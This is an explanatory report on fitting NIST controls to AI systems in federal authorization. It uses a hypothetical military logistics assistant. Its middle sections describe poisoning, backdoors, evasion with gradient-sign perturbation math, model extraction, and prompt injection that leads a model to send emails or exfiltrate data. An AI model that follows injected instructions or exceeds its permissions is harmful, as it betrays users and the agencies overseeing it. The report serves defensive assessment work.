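# AI-specific security controls and NIST control overlays in federal system accreditation

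## What is a federal security authorization, and what does an AI system add to it?

A federal security authorization is a formal decision by a senior US government official to accept the security risk of an information system and let it run. A favorable decision is called an authorization to operate (ATO), though people in defense often still use the older term "accreditation". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency inside the Commerce Department, writes the process and the catalogue of safeguards, called controls, that officials use to judge a system. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and Circular A-130, issued by the White House budget office, make a minimum set of those controls mandatory, according to NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). This requirement covers systems that agencies run themselves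 and systems that contractors run for them.

NIST first published the catalogue in 2005, long before anyone proposed running language models on government networks. Its controls suit databases and mail servers well enough, but it is harder to tell whether they also catch attacks specific to machine learning. Considering a particular system makes that easier to judge.

Suppose a defense logistics command wants an assistant for its mechanics and supply officers. The assistant is built on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The command bought the model from a company and paid a contractor to fine-tune it, or train it further, on several years of maintenance records. When a mechanic asks why a generator keeps failing, the assistant searches a store of manuals, supply bulletins and letters from suppliers, and writes an answer from the passages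 it finds. It can also send email, for instance to order a part. None of the material is classified, but some is sensitive because the records, taken together, show which vehicles are out of service and which parts the command cannot get.

### The process and the person who decides

NIST calls the process the Risk Management Framework (RMF) and divides it into seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. The full procedure is in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018).

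For the assistant, preparing means naming the people responsible and deciding where the system ends, including whether the company that hosts the model falls inside the boundary or is an outside supplier. The command then categorizes the system by the harm that a security failure would do, and selects controls to match. Engineers implement the controls and document how they did it. Assessors check that each control is in place, operates as intended, and produces the desired result. The third check is the most demanding for AI, because a filter can be installed and run as designed but still fail to stop attackers.

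An official then decides whether to authorize the system. NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official* defines this person as someone with the authority to take formal responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk to the agency's operations (including its mission and reputation), its assets or individuals. The official decides whether the mission justifies the risk that remains once the controls are in place, and answers for the result. Because the standard is acceptable risk, nobody has to show that the assistant can withstand every attack.

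The evidence package contains the security plan, which lists the controls and describes how the system meets them, and the assessors' report. It also contains a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which records the known weaknesses and a schedule for fixing them. The POA&M is poorly suited to weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix, because it is organized around completion dates.

Rise8, a software company, lists four kinds of decision an official can make: an ATO, a denial, a common control authorization and an authorization to use. A common control authorization covers safeguards that many systems share, such as the guards and locks at a data center. With an authorization to use, one agency relies on the evidence behind another agency's decision, typically for a cloud service. The command might use this kind of authorization for the cloud that hosts its model.

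Staff monitor a system for as long as it operates. On an ordinary system, they watch for failed controls and new vulnerabilities, and if a change is large enough, the official has to review the system again. Which changes count as large is less clear with the assistant. The supplier may swap in a newer model overnight, and the document store changes every day.

### From a harm rating to a list of controls

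NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) sets the categorization rules. The agency rates the potential harm from three kinds of loss: loss of confidentiality, which is the unauthorized disclosure of information; loss of integrity, which is its unauthorized modification or destruction; and loss of availability, which is a disruption of access to the information or the system. NIST defines "low" harm as a limited adverse effect on operations, assets or individuals, "moderate" as a serious one, and "high" as a severe or catastrophic one.

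For the logistics assistant the command might write:

SC = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

where SC stands for security category. Leaked records would tell an adversary which units are short of parts. A wrong part number or torque setting could put equipment out of action or injure someone. If the assistant goes down, on the other hand, mechanics can go back to the manuals. A companion standard, FIPS 200, takes the highest of the three ratings as the rating of the whole system, a rule known as the high water mark. The assistant is therefore a moderate-impact system. The reason for the rule is that the three losses tend to bring each other about: an intruder who can alter the list of permitted users can soon read everything else.

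The rating depends on the information in the system and the potential harm, and hardly at all on the technology. An ordinary searchable database of the same records would probably also be rated moderate and start from the same controls. The ability to send email might raise the integrity rating if the command carefully considers what a false order could do. But the three ratings don't indicate whether a system contains a language model.

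The controls are in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. This catalogue groups them into twenty families, each with a two-letter prefix, such as AC for access control, SR for supply chain risk management, and SI for system and information integrity. The controls address threats including hostile attacks, foreign intelligence services, human error, and natural disasters. The catalogue considers security in terms of both functionality, which is the strength of a protective mechanism, and assurance, which is the confidence one can have in it.

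Among other things, the control AC-2, Account Management, requires an organization to "review accounts for compliance with account management requirements" at an "organization-defined frequency". This frequency is an organization-defined parameter, a blank that NIST leaves for the agency to fill in with a value such as "every 90 days". Until the agency does so, an assessor has nothing definite to check. A lax value can make the control mostly ineffective.

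Control enhancements add to a base control and have their own numbers in parentheses. AC-2(3), Disable Accounts, requires the organization to disable accounts within a set time once they have expired, no longer belong to anyone, violate policy or have been idle too long. The deadline and the allowed idle time are again blanks. The control covers software accounts as well as people's, so it applies to the account the assistant uses to send mail.

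Agencies do not have to adopt the whole catalogue. A separate NIST volume, SP 800-53B, sets a starting baseline of controls for each impact level, plus a privacy baseline that does not depend on the level. For example, *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, on the reference site myctrl.tools, lists the base control AC-2 in all three security baselines. AC-2(3) is added at moderate, and AC-2(12), Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage, is added only at high. Several enhancements, including AC-2(7) on privileged accounts, are in no baseline. National security systems, meaning those for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work, follow a separate instruction, CNSSI 1253.

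A baseline is a starting point, and NIST expects agencies to tailor it to their mission, the threats they face and the technology they use. The command may drop a control on wireless access if the assistant has no wireless connection, replace a control that cannot work on its equipment with another safeguard, set the values that controls leave blank, and add controls that the baseline lacks. It records its reasons so that the authorizing official can see what it changed and why. AC-2(12), which the moderate baseline leaves out, is a good candidate to add because a sudden burst of mail to unfamiliar addresses is one of the few outward signs that somebody has taken over the assistant.

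Tailoring requires someone who knows what to add. A logistics command may have excellent network engineers but nobody who has ever attacked a language model. With an overlay, specialists make the tailoring decisions once for a type of system or technology, then publish them for others to apply on top of a baseline. An overlay can add controls, remove controls and change their values. NIST is still writing a set of overlays for AI.

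In the meantime, an agency starts from baselines that date from 2020. NIST revised the catalogue in August 2025, focusing on secure and reliable software patches, but did not change the baselines.

### What the model brings with it

Much of the assistant consists of ordinary servers, accounts, logs and network connections, and the usual controls apply to them. The model adds some unfamiliar parts. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which describes NIST's overlay project, lists training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as components that need protection.

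The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what the model produces for a given input. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files has the model, along with any training data it has memorized. Someone who can alter the files can change the assistant's behavior without editing any readable code. Controls on access and file integrity apply fairly naturally to weight files, as they do to other files.

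Training data is harder to guard because its influence persists in the model's weights, in a form that nobody can read. During training, software runs through a text, has the model assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, fragment of a word), and adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. If θ stands for the weights and w₁, w₂, … for the words, training adjusts θ to make the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁; θ) small over the whole text. Fine-tuning on maintenance records repeats the procedure with a narrower text. If enough records pair a certain fault with a certain pump, the model learns to recommend that pump without a programmer writing a rule, and it learns this just as readily if someone planted the records.

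The training pipeline consists of everything used to turn the data into the finished weights: the scripts that collect and filter the records, the computers that do the training, and the intermediate copies of the model. Most of it ran before the command had a system to authorize, and much of it ran on other organizations' machines. The company that trained the original model used its own data and hardware. An assessor who examines the assistant at the depot sees only the finished model.

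Once the assistant is running, its input also becomes a security risk. For each question, ordinary software combines the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt), the mechanic's question and the passages found by the search into one long text, which the model receives as a single sequence of words. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart; a well-written database query, for example, treats whatever a user types as a value to look up and never as an instruction. A language model has no such firm separation. Labels and training can teach it to give the standing instructions priority, but it still receives a sentence from a supplier's letter in the same sequence as those instructions. Since the assistant can send email, the model's output can also lead to actions carried out through a valid account with valid permissions.

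This strains the definitions in FIPS 199 a little. A tampered maintenance record is plainly a loss of integrity. But the assistant could also give a dangerous answer because of one odd sentence in a letter that the supplier was entitled to send, even if nobody had altered any record or model weight. That would be an integrity failure in the everyday sense, but it would be hard to identify any information that someone modified without authority. An agency can read the definition broadly enough to include this case, and probably should, but it has to think of doing so.

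Finally, the model's behavior makes assessment harder because its failures can't be traced to faulty lines of code. Ordinary programs also have bugs, and nobody tests a large one completely, but when such a program fails, an engineer can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and explain the correction to an assessor. When a model fails, its developers can train it further, which may change its behavior elsewhere, or put filters around it.

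Testing provides only limited assurance. Suppose assessors try 300 hostile inputs and the assistant resists them all. If those inputs were a random sample of the attacks it will face, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate of about 1 percent, because 0.99 to the 300th power is roughly 0.05. Real attackers keep trying variations until one works, so even the 1 percent figure underestimates a determined attacker's chance of success. In the catalogue's terms, AI complicates assurance more than functionality, because the command can install plenty of mechanisms but will struggle to say how far to trust them.

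### "AI" and "SI"

Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs executive agencies to replace the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the order adopts the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. The new term therefore includes even a simple program that forecasts tire wear, whereas "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's.

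On 20 October, NIST renamed its overlay project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), though the downloadable draft still has "AI" in its title. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became CAISSI, and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. The old and new terms will both be in use for years, because statutes, regulations, contracts and documents already in circulation keep their old wording. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms in December on pages of the State and Energy Departments.

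The new abbreviation, "SI", also has an older meaning. In SP 800-53, it has long been the prefix for the System and Information Integrity family. An overlay for "SI systems" may well adjust a control called SI-7, which covers the integrity of software, firmware and information on a mail server as much as on a language model. To avoid confusion, the rest of this report uses "AI" for the technology and "SI-" only for controls in that family.

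## Which attacks are peculiar to machine learning?

An intruder who guesses a password and copies the logistics assistant's weight files commits ordinary theft, even though the files hold a model. Other attacks work only because the target learned its behavior from data. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2 E2025) classifies them and leaves attacks on the surrounding servers and networks to conventional cybersecurity.

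A single model file can carry both an ordinary software attack and one peculiar to machine learning. Vassilev (2025) points out in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* that several common formats for storing models allow hidden code to run when a computer loads the file. That is a familiar software flaw, and scanners can look for it. But if somebody has trained the weights in that file to recommend the wrong pump, a scan will turn up only a long list of numbers, which Vassilev calls "meaningless to scan".

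### How NIST classifies the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues first divide AI systems into two types. Predictive AI assigns labels or estimates quantities, for example by marking vehicles in an aerial photograph or forecasting tire wear. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, as the logistics assistant does. The types overlap, since a language model can also do predictive work such as judging whether a review is favorable.

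Within each type, they classify an attack along four axes:

- **Life-cycle stage.** The attacker strikes either during training or after deployment.
- **Goal.** The attacker may want to disrupt the system (availability), make it give wrong results (integrity) or learn something confidential (privacy). For generative AI there is a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions that the owner has placed on the model's output.
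- **Capability.** This is what the attacker can touch: the training data, the model, the source code, the inputs, or the documents that a model reads while it runs. Some attackers can only send queries.
- **Knowledge.** In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, including the weights. In a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box attacks fall in between.

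A supplier who hides an instruction to the assistant in a letter is carrying out an integrity attack on a deployed generative system. The supplier controls a document and may know nothing about the model. A depot clerk who plants false maintenance records before the contractor fine-tunes the model may have the same goal, but this attack happens during training and requires control of the training data. Capability is probably the most useful axis for classifying attacks for an authorizing official, because it indicates which people could carry them out.

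The 2025 edition also gives the attacks numbers, so that other documents and compliance-checking products can refer to them precisely. NIST's overlay team has already borrowed the classes: Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, use them as the list of threats in a sample risk assessment. These are the main ones:

| NISTAML number | Attack | What the attacker does | Type of AI in the index |
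|---|---|---|---|
| .013 | Data poisoning | Inserts or alters training data | Both |
| .023 | Backdoor poisoning | Trains in a hidden response to a trigger | Both |
| .024 | Targeted poisoning | Changes the output for a few chosen inputs | Both |
| .011, .026, .051 | Model poisoning | Tampers with the model itself | .051 in both, the others predictive |
| .022, .025 | Evasion (.025 is black-box) | Alters an input to a trained model | Predictive |
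| .031 | Model extraction | Reconstructs a model from its answers | Predictive |
| .033 | Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Both |
| .038 | Data extraction | Gets a model to reproduce confidential data | Generative |
| .018 | Direct prompt injection | Types in text that overrides the developers' instructions | Generative |
| .015 | Indirect prompt injection | Plants instructions in material the model will read | Generative |

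The first two digits give the category: 01 is availability, 02 integrity, 03 privacy, 04 misuse and 05 the supply chain. The third digit identifies the attack. However, the prefix is a poor guide to what an attack can do. Prompt injection has an availability number, .018, but Vassilev and colleagues also list it under integrity, privacy and misuse, so an assessor who checked only the 02 numbers for integrity threats would miss it. The index also lacks two numbers that the body of the document uses, .016 and .017, and in June 2025 NIST posted a notice of an error on the page where the index begins.

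### What each kind of attack does

Poisoning means corrupting training data or a model so that it later misbehaves. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and its operators tend to notice because accuracy falls. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is an early case of poisoning. It kept learning from its conversations, and users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, after which Microsoft took it down. The logistics assistant would run a similar risk if the contractor kept retraining it on records that anyone at the depot could edit.

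Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey wore wigs to get fake driver's licenses past the face recognition of ID.me, an identity-checking service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

In a privacy attack on training data, someone learns about the data by studying the model's answers. Membership inference, for instance, often relies on models making smaller errors on examples they trained on, so an unusually small error suggests that a record was in the training data. Data extraction recovers the content itself. Researchers have extracted fragments of *New York Times* articles from language models by supplying one sentence and letting the model continue.

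Model extraction targets the model instead of its data. The attacker sends queries and uses the answers to work out the model's structure or weights, or to build a copy that behaves similarly. Using only queries, Carlini and colleagues recovered the size of commercial language models' internal layers and, up to some mathematical ambiguity, the weights of one layer. Recovering a whole model this way is far harder, but a partial copy is still useful to an attacker because many other attacks work better with knowledge of the model.

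Prompt injection is text that a language model reads as data but follows as an instruction. The attacker may be the user (direct injection) or a third party who plants the text in a web page, document or email (indirect injection), in which case the user is often the victim. Researchers have found injections that make a model send a user's uploaded data to an attacker by writing the data into a web address and then requesting that address. Vassilev and colleagues attribute prompt injection to models mixing instructions with data, and compare it to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form meant only for data.

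### Why tiny changes can fool a classifier

The logistics assistant has no camera, so consider another system, a classifier that looks for vehicles in photographs from a drone. Say it is linear, the simplest kind. It multiplies each input xᵢ (the brightness of one pixel, say) by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results with a constant b, and reports a vehicle if the total is above zero:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

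An attacker wants to hide a vehicle by lowering the score, but may change each input by no more than a small amount ε, so that a person looking at the picture sees nothing odd. If δᵢ is the change to input i, the score changes by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

The attacker can make each term as negative as possible separately. If the weight is positive, the input should go down by ε, and if it is negative, the input should go up by ε. In symbols, δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ). Every term then equals −ε|wᵢ|, and the score falls by

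ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 inputs, weights of plus or minus 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score falls by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. A vehicle that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, so the classifier misses it. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, each input has changed by at most 1 percent of its range.

Random noise of the same size would do almost nothing, because most of the changes would cancel out. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the standard deviation of the score is 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The deliberate change moves the score roughly 32 times as much. The gap widens with the number of inputs, n, because the deliberate effect grows with n and the random one only with √n. So a tester who finds that the classifier still labels noisy pictures correctly has learned very little about how it would perform under attack.

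Neural networks aren't linear, but over small distances many of them behave almost as if they were. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to design the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's error, meaning how fast the error L rises as each input rises, and moves every input one step in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where y is the correct label. A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and pulls the result back within the permitted range after each one.

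Keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than an agency might expect. An attacker needs the weights to compute the gradient directly, but can estimate it from the model's answers to queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, create a picture that fools it, and use that picture on the real target. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

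### Stickers, glasses and military cameras

Attackers usually can't edit the images inside a drone's computer, so they have to change the scene in a way that works from different distances and angles and in different lighting. They do this by optimizing a pattern over many simulated views at once, so that it works on average and not only in one photograph.

Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that caused face-recognition systems to miss the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misread them. The ShapeShifter attack fooled object detectors, which are harder to fool than classifiers because they examine many overlapping regions of an image at different scales.

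The military relevance is fairly direct. Vassilev and colleagues count infrared, lidar and synthetic aperture radar pictures as image data, so their classification of attacks covers them. An adversary can also paint its own trucks to fool a classifier, and access control on the classifier's computer can't prevent that. The published evidence for this is mostly experimental, however. The real-world evasion cases that Vassilev and colleagues discuss involve identity checks, phishing pages and malware, not fielded military sensors.

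### Adversarial training and certified robustness

Adversarial training is the most direct defense. For each training example, the software searches for the most damaging small change, then adjusts the weights to get the altered example right. Formally, it looks for weights θ that minimize the average of

max L(θ; x + δ, y), over all δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

This takes a lot of computing because the search runs repeatedly during training. It also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, for a reason that is easy to see in the linear classifier.

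Suppose each of the 1,000 inputs gives a faint hint, averaging 0.005 above zero when there is a vehicle and 0.005 below when there isn't, with random variation of 0.05. If every weight is 0.1, the combined score averages 0.5 for a vehicle with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the classifier is right about 99.9 percent of the time. The attack changes each input by 0.01, which moves the score by 1 toward the wrong answer, and the classifier is then right about 0.1 percent of the time. Because a change of 0.01 can reverse any hint of 0.005, adversarial training teaches the classifier to ignore these inputs. It has to rely on something the attacker can't hide with such small changes, like the overall shape. If shape alone is right 90 percent of the time, accuracy on ordinary pictures drops from 99.9 to 90 percent, but accuracy under attack rises from 0.1 to 90 percent.

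Real models show the same pattern. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) used adversarial training on a very large model with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The model classified about 94 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, and about 74 percent when an attacker could change each color value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Adversarial training therefore helps greatly, since ordinary models can exceed 99 percent on unaltered pictures but score close to zero under attack.

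That 74 percent is also only as good as the attacks the testers tried. Certified robustness replaces testing with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. In randomized smoothing, the main method for large networks, software adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability p above one half, the vote can't change as long as the attacker's alteration is shorter than

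R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. (Software has to estimate p from samples, so strictly the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.)

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports certified accuracy of 49 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for alterations up to a length of 0.5. The smoothed model classified 67 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, against roughly 76 percent for an ordinary network of the same design. Carlini and colleagues later raised the certified figure to 71 percent by using a separate model to remove the noise that smoothing adds before classification.

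These guarantees cover very small changes. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of length 0.64 spread evenly over them alters each by less than half of one brightness level. A sticker that covers 40 by 40 pixels and shifts each color value by half its range has a length of about 35, more than fifty times the certified limit. An official who reads that a vision model is "certifiably robust" should therefore ask what size and kind of change the certificate covers. Formal verification, which uses logical or mathematical analysis of the network, can also give guarantees, but it takes a lot of computation and doesn't yet scale to the largest models.

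In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still called it an open problem to design models that resist evasion without losing accuracy.

### What attackers have actually done

Criminals don't necessarily use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that were adversarial. Attackers had made these with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. White-box attacks are still worth testing because they show how badly a system can fail, but they are a poor predictor of the attacks it will soon face.

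ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. It draws on real-world attacks and on demonstrations by security researchers and red teams, who play the part of the attacker, according to *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE guide to choosing controls for AI (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025). Like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, ATLAS sorts attacks by tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims (such as reconnaissance or gaining initial access), and by the techniques used to achieve them. Many of its entries therefore describe steps also seen in conventional intrusions, whereas NIST's document covers only attacks that exploit learning from data.

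ATLAS also includes some academic work. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the notes on the September 2025 release, labels a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. An official with a limited budget can use these labels to deal with realized techniques first. But victims don't report every attack, and the absence of an incident is weak evidence of safety for systems that few outsiders have had a chance to attack.

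ATLAS is also updated more often than NIST's taxonomy. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS moved to monthly releases in 2026. A project with companies including Microsoft and CrowdStrike has added or updated more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them for language models and agents. Vassilev's slides describe NIST's taxonomy as "maintained annually", but as of early December 2026 NIST had apparently published no edition after March 2025. Most of the taxonomy's cases date from 2024 or earlier. For the logistics assistant, a sensible team would use NIST's axes to check that it hasn't overlooked a whole class of attack, and ATLAS to see which attacks people are using.

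### The limits that NIST admits

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the known defenses guarantee little. Modern cryptography often comes with proofs that it is secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms. Developers therefore mostly adopt defenses because they seem to work, and these often stop working. Carlini and Wagner got around ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated thirteen published defenses by designing attacks for each one. Tramèr also showed that detecting adversarial inputs is about as hard as classifying them correctly, so an agency can't rely on a filter to protect a weak model.

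Poisoning has a similar problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model's output can reveal about any one record, protects against membership inference and data reconstruction, but usually reduces accuracy. It doesn't prevent model extraction, because it protects the data and not the model.

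Another cited result is that if a language model has any probability of some unwanted behavior, there are prompts that will bring it out. Attackers may not be able to find those prompts, however, so Vassilev and colleagues still recommend adversarial testing before deployment, which can block many attacks and make the rest harder. They also suggest designing systems on the assumption that the model will sometimes produce malicious output. For the logistics assistant, that means planning for it to try to send emails it shouldn't.

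They deliberately do not address how an organization should decide whether to use a system with these weaknesses, and they do not recommend how much risk to accept.

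## Do the standard control baselines cover those attacks?

Saying that SP 800-53 "covers" an attack on a model can mean either that the catalogue contains a control that could help, or that a baseline selects that control, so agencies apply it unless they justify leaving it out. The difference matters because assessors don't normally check a system against controls that nobody selected. SR-4, for example, requires an organization to track where its systems, components and data come from. It suits training data well, but no baseline includes it.

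### Controls that work unchanged

Some controls apply to a model much as they apply to any other file. AC-3 (Access Enforcement) and AC-6 (Least Privilege) limit who can read or change the logistics assistant's weights file. SC-28 (Protection of Information at Rest) protects the stored copy, and AU-2 (Event Logging) can record who opened it. SI-7 requires tools that detect unauthorized changes. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Altering even one of several billion weights changes the hash. The moderate baseline includes all five controls.

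However, these controls protect files and accounts and do not address what the model has learned. If the contractor delivers poisoned weights, SI-7 helps prevent later changes to them but does not address the poisoning. Someone who copies a model by querying it may be using an authorized account, which AC-3 would not block.

### Controls written for ordinary software

RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning, is in all three security baselines. In practice a scanner mostly compares software versions and settings with lists of known flaws, so it will find an outdated library on the assistant's server but not a backdoor in the weights. An agency could usefully interpret RA-5 to include a monthly run of known attack prompts, but the control doesn't clearly require this. Enhancement RA-5(11), also in all three baselines, applies more easily to AI. It requires a public channel for reporting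 vulnerabilities, which a researcher who has tricked the assistant into sending mail can use.

SI-2, Flaw Remediation, requires an organization to correct flaws, test updates for side effects, and install security updates within a set time of their release. This assumes that somebody can write a fix, but nobody has a patch that stops prompt injection. The supplier may release a new model that resists some known injections, but it will also answer maintenance questions differently, in ways the command hasn't tested. A strict installation deadline could then make matters worse, because a team short of time may cut back on testing.

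SI-10, Information Input Validation, fits these attacks least naturally. It requires the organization to check that specified inputs are valid. myctrl.tools' *SI-10 Information Input Validation* reproduces NIST's example of a field that accepts only numbers from 1 to 100 and so rejects "387" and "abc". This works when somebody can define a valid input in advance. For the drone classifier, a valid input is a picture whose brightness values lie between 0 and 1. An attacker who shifts each value by 0.01 can stay inside that range, so the altered picture passes. For the assistant, almost any English sentence is valid. A filter can look for suspicious phrases, but it would have to judge whether a passage in a supplier's letter is information or an instruction, and the model itself gets that judgment wrong.

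The same page gives a Defense Department requirement that cloud systems validate all information inputs and document any exceptions. To report exceptions accurately, an engineer might have to list the assistant's whole document store as one.

SI-10(6), an enhancement called Injection Prevention, isn't in any baseline. It also relies on keeping commands apart from data, which is possible in a database query but not in a language model.

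### Does any control require robustness?

No control in the catalogue requires a model to keep giving correct answers when an attacker alters its inputs. A few come close:

- SI-10(3), Predictable Behavior, concerns how a system responds to invalid inputs, whereas an adversarial picture is usually a valid one.
- CA-8, Penetration Testing, requires somebody to attack the system but doesn't say how well the system must hold up. Only the high baseline includes it.
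- SA-15(1), Quality Metrics, requires a developer to define measures of quality at the start and provide evidence of meeting them. It is in no baseline.

SA-15(1) is probably the most useful of these. A contract for an image classifier could require 70 percent accuracy when an attacker can change each color value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The CIFAR-10 model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained would barely meet that requirement, and on pictures much easier to classify than drone images. But someone at the agency has to think of the metric and know what number is realistic.

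There is a similar gap for model extraction. AC-23, Data Mining Protection, addresses people who piece together a database's contents from many queries. Its suggested techniques include limiting the number and frequency of queries, which would also slow down someone copying a model. But the control protects stored data, so applying it to a model's weights requires a broad reading.

An agency can work around these gaps by defining what NIST calls capabilities, which are groups of controls that together achieve some purpose. NIST notes that assessors have traditionally passed or failed controls one at a time, but that authorization decisions ultimately depend on whether the system has the capabilities it needs. A drone program could define "recognizes vehicles in altered images" as a capability and support it with SA-15(1), CA-8 and a person who reviews doubtful pictures. The official would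 then have something concrete to judge, but nothing requires the program to do this.

### What the baselines select

The table lists seven controls that seem relevant to attacks on models and shows where each appears in SP 800-53B. The last column shows whether MITRE's SAFE-AI guide includes the control among those that AI affects.

| Control | What it requires, roughly | Baselines that select it | Listed in SAFE-AI |
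|---|---|---|---|
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | Check that specified inputs are valid | Moderate and high | Yes |
| SR-4, Provenance | Document the origin and history of systems, components and their data | None | Yes |
| SI-15, Information Output Filtering | Check that a program's output matches what is expected | None | No |
| SI-19(6), Differential Privacy | Add random noise to results computed from personal data | None (SI-19 itself is in the privacy baseline) | No |
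| SI-20, Tainting | Plant data that will reveal whether someone has taken information out | None | Yes |
| AC-23, Data Mining Protection | Detect and prevent unauthorized data mining | None | Yes |
| SA-11(2), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | Have the developer work out likely threats and look for weaknesses | None (SA-11 itself is in the moderate, high and privacy baselines) | No |

Of the seven, only SI-10 is in a security baseline, and it is arguably the hardest to apply to a language model. The developer of a moderate-impact system has to test the system under SA-11 but doesn't have to consider who might attack it and how.

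An agency can also end up without SI-10, which NIST lists with SI-7 among the controls that support only integrity. Suppose an agency rates a chatbot moderate for confidentiality, because it summarizes sensitive reports, and low for integrity. The high water mark makes the chatbot a moderate-impact system. But because the low baseline lacks both controls, the agency may remove them if a risk assessment supports this and security-relevant information stays protected. That reasoning works better for a conventional database than for a language model, because an injected instruction can make the model reveal the reports. The logistics assistant keeps both controls because the command rated its integrity moderate.

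The command could correct these omissions through tailoring, at least on paper, by adding SR-4 and SA-11(2) to its security plan with a few lines of explanation.

### MITRE's SAFE-AI

Kressel and colleagues published SAFE-AI in April 2025 to help with this, when NIST had issued no guidance on applying its controls to AI. SAFE-AI changes three steps of the Risk Management Framework (prepare, select and assess) and leaves the other four largely unchanged. Its core is a table of 40 threats, nearly all tied to techniques in ATLAS. For each threat, SAFE-AI explains the concern, lists relevant controls, and describes the residual risk (what remains after the controls are in place). It sorts the controls by the part of the system they apply to: the environment (such as networks and storage), the AI platform (the software), the model, or the data.

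Checking some of their entries against SP 800-53B gives the following:

| Threat | Controls in SAFE-AI | How many are in the moderate baseline? | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | AC-14, CM-7, SC-7, SC-8, SI-4, SI-10 | All 6 | The data used for validation may itself be incomplete or unrepresentative |
| Model poisoning | SR-3 | The only one | Attacks may go unnoticed despite vigilant testing |
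| Evasion | AC-2(12), AC-4(15), SI-10 | 1 (SI-10) | Carefully crafted input is hard to prevent |
| Model exposure | 15 controls, many of them on access | 13 | Routine use may reveal information about the model |
| Direct prompt injection | AC-3, SI-3, SI-4, SI-10 | All 4 | The model may have unknown flaws that harmless-looking text can exploit |
| Indirect prompt injection | AC-6, AU-6, CM-5, SI-3, SI-4, SI-10 | All 6 | The same |

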